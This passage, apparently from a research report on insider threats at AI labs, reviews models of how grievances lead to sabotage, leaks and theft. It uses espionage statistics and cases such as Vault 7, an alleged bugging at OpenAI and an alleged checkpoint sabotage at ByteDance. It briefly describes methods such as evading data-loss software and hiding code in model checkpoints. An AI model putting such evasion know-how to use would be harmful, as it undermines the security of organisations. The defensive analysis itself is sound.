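Shaw and Sellers (2015) give the most widely used account of how a grievance that most people would get over turns into a crime. Their paper, *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Drawing on earlier case collections, including Keeney and colleagues' study, they argue that risk builds up through a series of steps in roughly the same order from case to case. One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified documents in 2010.

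1. Personal predispositions are vulnerabilities that people bring with them to the job. They include some medical and psychiatric conditions, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, and contacts with hostile groups. Manning had long had connections to the hacker community.
2. Stressors put pressure on those vulnerabilities. They can be personal, professional or financial, from a death in the family to a bad performance review. Manning had been through family breakdown, bullying and lost jobs before running into trouble in the army.
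3. Concerning behavior is conduct that supervisors or colleagues could notice, such as absences, quarrels and security violations. Manning posted a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube and reacted violently to counseling about performance.
4. A problematic organizational response ignores the warning signs or makes matters worse. The army disregarded a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Manning, as well as psychological advice against deployment. After a violent episode it took away Manning's weapon but not the access to classified systems.
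5. The hostile act usually follows some planning, which other people may notice. Manning offered the material to two news organizations, and hackers knew about the plans.

Shaw and Sellers say that very few employees go through all the steps, and that good management or other factors can take someone off the path. The fourth step matters most to the argument for fair treatment because it is the one the employer controls. It also suggests how a grievance can outlast the anger that began it, since someone whose complaint gets no answer, or a humiliating one, has a second wrong to resent.

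In one of their cases, a company justifiably dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' communications. Several years later the former officer began hacking the company and, after being caught, said the motive was the abrupt, rude and angry way security staff had handled the matter. The company could have dismissed the officer just as firmly but more courteously. The case fits the finding from organizational justice research that the way people are treated affects how they react to a bad outcome, although the explanation comes from an offender with an obvious interest in blaming someone else.

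Dismissal is an especially risky moment, but Shaw and Sellers overstate its share of sabotage. They write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against information systems in critical infrastructure. In Keeney and colleagues' sample, only 59% of the saboteurs had left the organization, and employers had fired about half of those.

A deeper weakness is that the model can fit almost anyone after the event. Shaw and Sellers apply it to Benedict Arnold, who betrayed the American side in 1780, and to a contractor who committed a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. They assert that normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts, but their list of predispositions includes anxiety, depression and extreme shyness. According to Lang, about a quarter of adults have clinical levels of anxiety or depression at some point in their lives. Many harmless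 people therefore fit the start of the path, and Shaw and Sellers say that the ability to predict who will do harm is not well established.

Lang provides better evidence that something important happens during employment. Of the 200 or so convicted spies, all but one appear to have joined the government without intending to betray it. That leaves an employer some room for influence, but less than it may seem, because the problems that developed later included debt and loyalty to another country as well as grievances.

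### CERT's model: expectations that nobody checked

CERT researchers Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) built a more specific model for computer sabotage in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*. They used the 30 of the 49 sabotage incidents that had enough information to trace events over time. Their model consists of feedback loops, in which a change has effects that either strengthen or weaken it.

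The first loop begins before the employee is unhappy, with some freedom or privilege, such as control over a network or permission to keep personal files on it. Nobody objects, so the employee comes to expect it and then to expect more. CERT's researchers blame lax management for letting these expectations grow. Then a "precipitating event", as they call it, removes the freedom or recognition the employee has got used to. For example, a new supervisor may start to enforce a rule that everyone had ignored, or someone else may get the promotion the employee expected.

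An employee becomes disgruntled and starts to come in late or argue with colleagues. Managers respond with a reprimand, a demotion or tighter limits on access. These sanctions sometimes stop the bad behavior, but in other cases they add to the disgruntlement, which leads to worse behavior and further sanctions. At some point the employee starts to prepare an attack, perhaps by creating a secret account or sabotaging the backups. A secret account makes later preparations harder to detect, which may encourage a cautious saboteur to continue.

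The final feedback loop, which CERT calls the trust trap, involves managers. Managers who trust their staff may monitor them less and so discover fewer warning signs, which seems to confirm that their trust was justified. This suggests that trust alone may not protect a workplace, though the fault lies in letting checks lapse rather than in trusting people.

The opening case in Keeney and colleagues' study follows the model closely. A system administrator at a defense manufacturer had built and run the company's network alone, and became angry when this role shrank. The administrator moved the software that ran the factory onto a single server and bullied a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired the administrator for abusing colleagues, a hidden program deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off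 about 80 people.

Moore and colleagues report that all 30 insiders had unmet expectations, which they define as unsatisfied assumptions that something would or would not happen at work. Almost every employee has some of those, so the finding does little to distinguish these insiders from other employees. The researchers also chose cases based on the information available, and warn that the results can't be generalized with any confidence.

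Employees can have their expectations disappointed without being treated unfairly. Many of the employees in the model lost privileges they should never have had. An outsider might side with the new supervisor, but the employee would feel just as wronged. CERT suggests that managers state the rules early and apply them to everyone. This remedy is partly about fairness and partly about strictness, and its effect is uncertain because the case files rarely showed whether any countermeasure worked.

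The same sequence could easily occur at an AI lab. A company that let its researchers copy models freely when it was small will have to restrict copying as the models become more dangerous. Each restriction could be a precipitating event for someone who has come to see that access as part of the job. A lab that limits access from the start, and explains why, has fewer privileges to take away.

### Joshua Schulte and the Vault 7 leak

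Joshua Schulte's case includes nearly everything in both models, and involved the theft of valuable digital tools from people expected to be good at security. Schulte joined the CIA in 2010 and wrote software for breaking into foreign targets' computers. He worked in a small branch whose members had a good deal of control over their own network.

Schulte fell out with a colleague in the branch, and the quarrel became serious in the winter of 2015 to 2016. He told managers and security staff that the colleague had threatened to kill him. The colleague also complained about Schulte. Managers moved both to other teams to separate them, which Schulte took as punishment for reporting a threat. He kept complaining to more senior people and applied to a Virginia court for a protective order against the colleague, but he did not get what he wanted.

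In April 2016, after the move, managers took away Schulte's rights over a project he had worked on. He used his administrator powers to restore them. The agency sent him a written warning and removed his administrator rights on the system that stored the branch's code and documents. But according to prosecutors, the staff who did this missed his access to the underlying server. Prosecutors said that on April 20 he used it to roll the system back to an earlier state in which his rights were intact, copy backup files of the entire collection, return the system to its current state and delete the logs. They said he sent the files to WikiLeaks within weeks. He stayed at the CIA until November, complained again when he left, and took a job at a private company in New York.

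WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. An internal CIA task force reported that October that the employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes of data and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. It also found that users had shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and that it might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the material.

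Schulte denied the theft, and his lawyers argued that the network was so badly protected that many other people could have taken files from it. A first jury failed to agree on the main charges in 2020, but a second convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these crimes and for possessing child sexual abuse images. The judge found that spite and a sense of grievance had motivated the leak.

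It is hard to say how far fairer treatment would have helped. The CIA listened to Schulte at some length and moved both him and the colleague he was in dispute with. His complaint mainly concerns correctability, one of Leventhal's rules for a fair procedure, because he could appeal but nobody would reverse the decision. An independent investigator who explained the outcome might have calmed him down, or he might have accepted nothing short of the colleague's dismissal. A careful check of his remaining access would have stopped this particular theft, whatever he felt about the agency.

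Schulte's grievance was no secret, however, and it had been growing for months. The CIA had enough information to connect an angry employee, who had already restored his own privileges once, with the systems he could still reach. The amount of data is also comparable to a large AI model, since a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Schulte apparently wanted to hurt the agency, so he didn't need a buyer.

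### Stealing work that feels like one's own

Theft for gain appears less uniform than sabotage. CERT's researchers had found one distinct pattern in almost every sabotage case, but according to an excerpt from their later work, published on InformIT, they could not find a single pattern for the theft of intellectual property and ended up with two. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) describes both, based on 48 thefts that ended in prosecution in the United States.

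In 27 cases the thief was an "entitled independent," someone acting mostly alone who wanted the information for a new job or a side business. Three quarters stole material from their own area of work, and 37% had helped to develop what they stole. They seem to have felt that the material belonged to them, even though 41% had agreed in writing that it did not. Few tried to hide what they were doing. Just over half stole within a month of resigning, and more than a third had no particular plan for what they took.

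Dissatisfaction played a part in a third of these cases, usually after the employer had refused a raise, a promotion or a request to relocate. One employee who was denied a raise took the client database and threatened to put the company out of business. In the other two thirds there was no sign of dissatisfaction, and the sense of ownership was apparently enough of a motive.

Good treatment can feed that sense of ownership. One of CERT's researchers met an employee at significant risk whose company had told him that his efforts had saved it "millions of dollars." The praise strengthened his belief that he had a claim on the product. A lab that tells its researchers how much they contributed to a model may be treating them fairly and encouraging the same belief. Labs still have reason to give credit, since in Adams's terms an employee whose contribution goes unrecognized feels underpaid.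 But employees can easily mistake recognition for ownership, so a lab would do well to say plainly which one it is giving.

The other 21 cases had an "ambitious leader," a person inside or outside the company who recruited employees to steal for some larger purpose, such as setting up a competitor or taking an entire team to one. These thefts took more planning and deception. Only 10% showed any dissatisfaction, because the recruits were acting on promises of a better future elsewhere. All 12 thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company belonged to this group.

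### Money, loyalty and resentment among spies

The largest collection of cases is *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), which analyzes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses, including leaks, economic espionage and illegal exports of technology. Coders working from public sources recorded every motive they found for each person and judged which one mattered most.

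Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209 people, and divided loyalties, meaning commitment to another country or cause, for 52. Disgruntlement came third, with 27 people (13%). Herbig defines it as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually about treatment at work. It was the only motive the coders found for 11 people.

If secondary motives are counted as well, the share of cases involving disgruntlement rises to about 28% (59 cases). Many spies apparently resented their employer but acted mainly for some other reason, and a resentful employee may find it easier to take a foreign government's money. Single motives have also become less common, according to Herbig's figures. About two thirds of people who began spying before 1980 had only one known motive, compared with one third of those who began in 1990 or later.

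In that most recent group, disgruntlement was the only or main motive for 10 of 67 people (15%). This is about twice the share for the 1980s, when spying for money peaked, and slightly below the share for earlier decades. Over the same period, divided loyalties grew to 35%, making them almost as common a motive as money. If recent spies are the best guide to who might steal model weights, attachment to another country or cause is a bigger problem than resentment of an employer.

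British data support the same conclusion. For its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the UK government's authority on protective security, examined more than 120 cases from the public and private sectors. The main motive was financial gain in 47% of cases, ideology in 20% and revenge in just 6%. Most of the insiders studied had disclosed sensitive information or abused an internal process, and few had committed sabotage.

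| Type of act | Cases | What the researchers recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (Keeney and colleagues) | 49 | A grievance before the incident | 85% |
| Sabotage (Keeney and colleagues) | 49 | Revenge as at least one motive | 84% |
| Theft by an entitled independent (Moore and colleagues) | 27 | Signs of job dissatisfaction | 33% |
| Theft with an ambitious leader (Moore and colleagues) | 21 | Signs of job dissatisfaction | 10% |
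| Espionage and related offenses (Herbig) | 209 | Disgruntlement as the only or main motive | 13% |
| Espionage and related offenses (Herbig) | 209 | Disgruntlement as a motive of any strength | 28% |
| Mixed, mostly disclosure and abuse of process (CPNI) | Over 120 | Revenge as the main motive | 6% |

### How far to trust the difference

The gap between sabotage and the other acts is very wide, but part of it comes from how the researchers chose their cases. Keeney and colleagues included only incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to sabotage the organization or harm a person, and left out those in which the insider acted mainly for money or to steal information. Insiders selected for wanting to do harm are likely to want revenge, and 84% of them did. The figure describes saboteurs well, but it doesn't measure how often insiders in general act from grievance.

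The researchers also counted different things. An employee can have a grievance that didn't cause the crime, whereas identifying a main motive means judging what did cause it. Signs of dissatisfaction appear in a case file only if someone recorded them. If Moore and colleagues had interviewed their thieves at length, they might have found resentment in many more than 23%. Some practitioners suspect that people who seem to act from greed or conviction are usually disgruntled too. They may be right, but a close enough investigation will find some resentment in most employees, including those who never commit a crime.

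The main problem with incident data is that most collections have no comparison group of employees who had similar jobs and did nothing wrong. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished analysis in which 92% of spies had experienced at least one negative event at work before they handed over secrets. These events included poor performance reviews, stressful environments and interpersonal problems. Nobody can tell whether 92% is high without knowing what share of honest employees go through the same things.

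A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing number. Let *c* be the share of incidents committed by people with a grievance, and *b* the share of all staff who have one. Staff without a grievance make up 1 − *b* of the workforce and commit 1 − *c* of the incidents. If everyone offended at their rate, the number of incidents would fall to (1 − *c*)/(1 − *b*) of what it is now. If grievance is what makes the difference between the two groups, the share of the risk that comes from it, called *g* in the earlier formula, is therefore

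*g* = 1 − (1 − *c*)/(1 − *b*)

For sabotage, *c* is 0.85. If a fifth of all staff have a grievance, *g* is 0.81, and if half do, it is still 0.70. The conclusion that grievance matters for sabotage therefore holds for a wide range of guesses about how common grievance is. For theft of intellectual property, signs of dissatisfaction give a *c* of 0.23. If a fifth of ordinary staff show similar signs, *g* is only about 0.04 overall and about 0.16 for the entitled independents alone. If 23% of ordinary staff show them, the overall *g* is zero. On these figures, thieves may be hardly more dissatisfied than other staff.

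The collections also contain only insiders who were caught, and usually only those who were prosecuted. Employers often keep incidents quiet to avoid bad publicity. The chance of being caught probably depends on the motive. People tend to notice sabotage because a system stops working, and aggrieved insiders often talk. In the sabotage cases, 58% of the saboteurs had told others about their negative feelings or their wish to cause harm. A patient thief who works for a foreign state and never complains may go undetected.

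If half of all thieves had a grievance, and investigators caught 60% of those but only 30% of the rest, two thirds of the thieves they caught would have a grievance. This bias would make grievance look more common than it is, so the true shares for theft and espionage could be lower still. The bias could also run the other way, because a company may prefer to settle quietly with an employee it has treated badly, and that case would never reach a court database.

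Hindsight also distorts the evidence. Keeney and colleagues worked backward from the harm to the moment when the insider first had the idea, using a list of several hundred questions. They interviewed investigators and company representatives, but only one of the insiders. People who know that an insider did harm tend to remember the quarrels that seem to explain it. Herbig warns that spies justify themselves once caught, and calls the ranking of their motives subjective. An employee who sold secrets to pay off debts may prefer to blame their employer.

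### What the figures suggest about model weights

These problems make any single percentage unreliable, but the difference between types of act is probably real. Someone who destroys a company's data usually gains nothing except the damage, so they must have some reason to want it. Someone who steals a valuable file gains the file itself, so grievance is only one of many possible reasons for the theft, and often not a necessary one.

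In the earlier example, better management removed a fifth of the grievance share of a 1% yearly risk. If *g* is 0.8, this lowers the risk to 0.84%. If *g* is in Herbig's range of 13% to 28%, the risk falls only to between 0.94% and 0.97%. The 30% assumed in that example now looks high for theft.

The right value depends on who takes the weights and why. A foreign government that recruits an engineer resembles CERT's ambitious leader, and better management would seldom remove the motive, although a contented engineer might be more likely to report a recruitment attempt. An engineer who copies a model on the way to a competitor resembles the entitled independent. Grievance matters in perhaps a third of these cases at most, and the weeks around a resignation deserve the most attention.

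Grievance is by far the most common background to insider sabotage. A lab that worries about an employee corrupting training data or planting a hidden behavior in a model therefore has good reason to take complaints seriously. Fair treatment may help most against sabotage, which RAND's security levels for weights don't cover.

Leaks are the hardest incidents to classify by motive. Someone who publishes weights gains no exclusive use of them, which makes the act more like sabotage than theft, and Schulte's motives fit that reading. But leakers can also believe they are serving the public, and the CPNI found ideology as a motive more than three times as often as revenge. None of the motive figures above separates leakers from spies and thieves, so nobody can yet say how many leakers had a grievance against their employer.

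## Insider cases at AI developers

The third premise of the argument for fair treatment is that the link between grievance and insider crime also applies to model weights at AI labs. This has not been tested directly, because no employee is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier lab's weights. The closest evidence comes from insiders who took other things from AI and technology companies or damaged those companies' work. Resentment of an employer is the reported motive in only one of the main cases, the sabotage of training runs at ByteDance.

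### Leaks by people outside the lab

Weights have leaked, but not through the staff of the companies that trained them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to outside researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had given copies to many people it did not employ, so the leak was a breach of the license, not theft by an employee.

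In January 2024, an unreleased model from the French developer Mistral appeared online under the name "miqu." Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer that had early access. Mistral could have prevented that leak by giving out fewer copies, but not by treating its own staff better.

The lack of a known theft of weights by an employee is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the people able to copy weights at frontier labs have had a combined 5,000 person-years of access, an invented figure. If each person had a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a year, the rate in the earlier examples, the expected number of thefts would be 0.5, and the chance of none would be about 61%. A lab could also miss a theft or keep quiet about one. The CIA might never have noticed Joshua Schulte's theft if WikiLeaks had not published the files.

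### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the OpenAI conference room

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder around September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind the television in a meeting room that executives used. Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that a specialized OpenAI team found it while sweeping the room for surveillance devices.

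Alfozan had joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its platform for AI agents. He had no authority to use the room, which only executives and their assistants could reserve. He allegedly exploited an employee's ordinary freedom to walk around the office and ask questions. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes an FBI affidavit alleging that Alfozan asked an internal AI assistant which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met, about six weeks before the recorder was placed. The affidavit also links him to a chatbot account in his wife's name that someone used to design an encrypted recorder. Cameras elsewhere in the office placed him near the room on ten days in September.

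OpenAI and the FBI did not act against him immediately. By October 5 a camera was in the room, and it recorded him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his identification and a second circuit board of the same make. They removed the board. He later sent the company a list of items stolen from the bag, which included cash, headphones and sunglasses but not the board. OpenAI told Forlini it had restricted the suspect's access to its systems and parts of the office between the discovery and the arrest. Forlini calls the suspect's return to the room a breakdown in security, although the camera suggests investigators may have been waiting for him.

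OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. It is less clear what else he may have obtained. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the recorder's memory card. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many about possible trade secrets. OpenAI believes the recorder was installed around September 28, so if the recordings span the month, some must have come from another device or an earlier installation. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege he uploaded files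 to Dropbox and photographed confidential material.

The first public documents gave no motive and did not allege that a foreign government had directed him (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). In an October 18 memo arguing for keeping him in jail, prosecutors said he was often in touch by WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new Saudi AI initiative (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*). In May 2026 this person told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. He replied "100," which prosecutors read as agreement. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly said he would stay until his stock vested.

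He also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, at the start of his parental leave, and a note titled "Riyadh tasks" that included finding an apartment. After his arrest, his wife and son left the country on a flight that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked. The defense says that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

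The published allegations do not describe a grievance, such as a quarrel with a manager, a refused promotion or a complaint about pay. Alfozan's lawyer said he was "proud" to work at OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*), but a defense lawyer would be expected to say so. If prosecutors are right about the messages, he had an attractive offer at home and some feeling of national loyalty, and OpenAI could have done little about either by managing him better. But many expatriates are asked to come home, and an invitation to change jobs does not show that he was told to spy.

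The case for espionage looked weaker by late November. On November 24, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk, allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. At an October hearing, Tse had been troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay any bail in full. Under the November terms, Alfozan was to put up half the bond himself and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

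The defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answer that their investigation is not over. Focal News reported on December 3, in *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), that they have since asked a judge to revoke his bond, again citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, and that his lawyer says he has complied with every condition. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, and he faces up to five years in prison. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, points out that the single charge is for secret recording, not espionage. The jury may therefore reach a verdict without deciding the motive for any recording.

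### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding's case has gone further through the courts. Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centers where it trains and runs large AI models, which gave him legitimate access to confidential information about them. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* sets out the original charges from March 2024, which allege that he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that divides work among them. They would help a company build the systems that produce model weights, but did not include the weights themselves.

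Google ran software meant to catch confidential data leaving its network. Ding allegedly got past it by pasting text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. In December 2023 he allegedly had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work in the United States when he was in China.

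According to the indictment, Google searched his past network activity only after learning late that month that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. The uploads had started more than a year and a half earlier, in 2022, so a restriction on copying would have had to be effective by then to prevent the loss.

Prosecutors later added charges, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each trade secret count. His lawyers had argued that the documents could not be secrets because Google let so many employees open them.

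The verdict bears on Ding's motive because both crimes depend on what he intended or knew. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than Google. For economic espionage, they had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected with one. The jury therefore found more than careless copying, but it did not have to decide whether patriotism mattered to him or he mainly wanted to get rich.

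The timeline suggests that ambition motivated him. About three weeks after the first alleged upload, the head of a young Chinese technology company wrote to offer him the post of chief technology officer. Potential investors allegedly heard that he owned 20% of that company. By May 2023 he had founded another, which promised software for training large models. One of its documents cited experience with Google's platform, said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it," and mentioned adapting it to China's national conditions. The reference to China could reflect patriotism or be a sales pitch to Chinese investors. The charges don't describe any dispute with Google or any sign that he felt badly treated there.

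### Employees who leave for a rival

Disputes between American technology companies more often involve an employee who changes jobs. In August 2025 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok models. The complaint alleged that Li sold about $7 million of xAI stock, accepted a job at OpenAI, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system on July 25, and resigned three days later. It also alleged that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI said it discovered the copying when it reviewed its security logs in August, and that Li later admitted, at a meeting his lawyer attended, that he had taken files.

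A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to protect xAI while its case against Li was pending, and was not a finding that Li had stolen anything. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain secrets. A judge dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to revise it.

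xAI's account does not include a grievance. In that respect Li resembles most of CERT's "entitled independents." The stock sale is open to more than one reading. Li may have been preparing to leave with everything he could, or he may have wanted to turn shares in a private company into cash before changing jobs, as plenty of honest employees do.

OpenAI made a similar accusation about a former employee on October 14, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, reports that the unnamed employee had come from Apple and went back after six months. OpenAI alleges that the employee sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight on the last day. The files included pictures of the device and manufacturing data, but OpenAI did not claim that they contained weights. It also alleges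 that the employee presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives.

Apple denies the allegation. It says that it forbids new staff to use confidential material from earlier jobs, that it found no OpenAI files on its servers, and that the phone numbers OpenAI supplied did not match the employee's work number. Apple had already sued OpenAI in July, alleging that former Apple staff took hardware secrets with them, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI's October filing asked the court for time to investigate before deciding whether to bring a claim against Apple. Each company has an interest in making the other's recruits look like thieves, so the filings are poor evidence of the employees' motives.

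Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files from a project server that he was authorized to use. He left the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought later in 2016. Waymo became suspicious when a supplier mistakenly copied one of its employees on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's design. Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for stock then worth about $245 million.

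Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret and admitted he had meant to benefit himself. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving his sentence.

Google had paid Levandowski about $120 million, but when he left he wrote to its co-founder Larry Page that he wanted to be in the driver's seat and felt as if he were in the trunk. He may have felt wronged or just wanted to run his own company. A lab can respond to a grievance with an apology or a fairer procedure, but it can't put every ambitious engineer in charge.

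### Sabotage of training runs at ByteDance

The case that best supports the third premise involves damage rather than theft. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company denied rumors that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 specialized chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected.

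The intern had ordinary access to the computers on which colleagues trained their models. Anonymous accusers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, alleged that the intern hid malicious code in checkpoints, the files that save a partly trained model. When a colleague loaded one, they said, the code ran and could stop experiments at random or quietly spoil their results. They also alleged that the intern attended colleagues' troubleshooting meetings and changed the attack in response. ByteDance has not confirmed these details, and the intern reportedly denied responsibility. The company sued the intern in a Beijing court in November 2024 for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology.

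Chinese media reported that the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. That is a complaint about distributive justice, and perhaps also about procedural justice if the intern had no say in the decision. A lack of computing power is a likely source of grievance at any AI developer, and here it may have led to the kind of harm most often associated with grievance.

However, the report about motive comes from the press, not a court. Most interns at an AI company probably want more computing power, but very few attack their colleagues' experiments. Self-interest is also hard to rule out. On a shared system, stopping other people's jobs can free chips for one's own work, and a researcher's project looks better when rival projects fail.

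A lab could have limited the damage without resolving the dispute. If the accusers are right about the method, preventing saved models from running code when loaded would have blocked part of the attack. If the motive was resentment, a fair process for requesting more chips might have removed it.

### Motives across the cases

In the table, "found" means a verdict or guilty plea established the point, "alleged" means prosecutors or a company have asserted it in court, and "reported" means it comes from the press. A dash means the public record contains nothing about the motive, which does not show that it was absent. Nationality alone does not count as a foreign tie, and "gain" means profit other than a new job.

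| Case | Act | Grievance | Gain | Job move | Foreign tie | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Secret recording (alleged) | — | — | Alleged | Alleged | Unclear |
| Ding, Google | Theft of trade secrets (found) | — | Found | Alleged | Found | — |
| Li, xAI | Copying of files (alleged) | — | — | Alleged | — | — |
| Unnamed employee, OpenAI | Copying of files (alleged, and Apple denies receiving any) | — | — | Alleged | — | — |
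| Levandowski, Google | Theft of a trade secret (found) | Dissatisfaction reported | Found | Reported | — | — |
| ByteDance intern | Sabotage (alleged) | Reported | — | — | — | — |

All five people accused of taking information had another job or company in view, and only Levandowski is known to have shown any dissatisfaction. This matches the larger collections of cases, in which grievance is common among saboteurs and much less common among thieves and spies. But the way these cases became public exaggerates the pattern. A company is most likely to sue when a former employee joins a competitor, and federal prosecutors are especially interested in foreign connections. An engineer who copied files out of spite and never used them would probably be neither sued nor prosecuted.

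The documents are also a poor source of evidence on unfair treatment, and the grievance column is empty partly because of who wrote them. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant resented the employer, and a company suing a former engineer has no reason to mention that it broke a promise to that engineer or refused to hear a complaint. A defendant might mention it, but that would give the other side evidence of a motive.

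Even a random sample of five would be weak evidence of how common grievance is among such thieves. If a third of them had a visible grievance, a random five would include one or none about 46% of the time. If half did, this would still happen about 19% of the time. The cases do count against a much higher share. If 85% of thieves had a visible grievance, as among saboteurs, the chance of seeing it in at most one of five would be about 0.2%. That calculation assumes a random sample and complete records, but these cases were not randomly sampled and their records are incomplete.

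The table lists almost no ideological cases, but that is weak evidence that AI employees don't act from conviction. A lab may prefer to dismiss someone who leaks on principle rather than prosecute them, because a trial would draw attention to their objections. Someone who released weights in protest could also do so only once, so there might be no smaller cases beforehand to serve as a warning.

These cases therefore give no reason to raise the estimate of how much grievance contributes to theft. Its role in sabotage looks as large as before, but this rests on one disputed example. The cases are uncertain evidence about weights because people took, or allegedly took, know-how, designs and conversations. A single well-documented theft of weights by an aggrieved researcher would raise the count of cases involving grievance from one in five to two in six, and would be the only one of the six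 to involve weights.

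## Pay and equity as a source of grievance and as a safeguard

The fourth premise of the argument for fair treatment is that a lab can do something about grievance. Pay is a good test of this premise because a lab sets its own salaries and stock grants and can change them quickly. Stock can also deter employees from stealing model weights, since they might lose it if they did. But grants large enough to deter theft also create very wide pay gaps between colleagues.

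### How lab pay works

A frontier lab typically pays its researchers a salary, sometimes a bonus, and equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. Equity often makes up most of their pay. Some employees receive options, which let them buy shares later at a price set on the day of the grant. Others receive restricted stock units, which are promises of shares.

An employee's grant vests, or becomes theirs, in installments, commonly over four years. Usually nothing vests during the first year, a wait called the cliff, and then the first 25% vests at once (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). Employees who resign or lose their jobs forfeit whatever has not vested, so someone who leaves before the cliff ends gets no stock. Similarly, employees have to stay until a certain date to keep a retention bonus.

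Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, so some labs arrange tender offers, in which investors or the company buy shares from employees at a set price. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes one that Anthropic was preparing in February 2026. After a company lists on a stock exchange, employees can sell their shares to anyone, usually once a lock-up period ends. A lock-up delays the sale of shares that employees already own, unlike forfeiture, which takes away unvested shares.

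### What the labs paid in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). That average was about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before going public, and total stock compensation equaled 46% of OpenAI's revenue, versus an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies (The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*).

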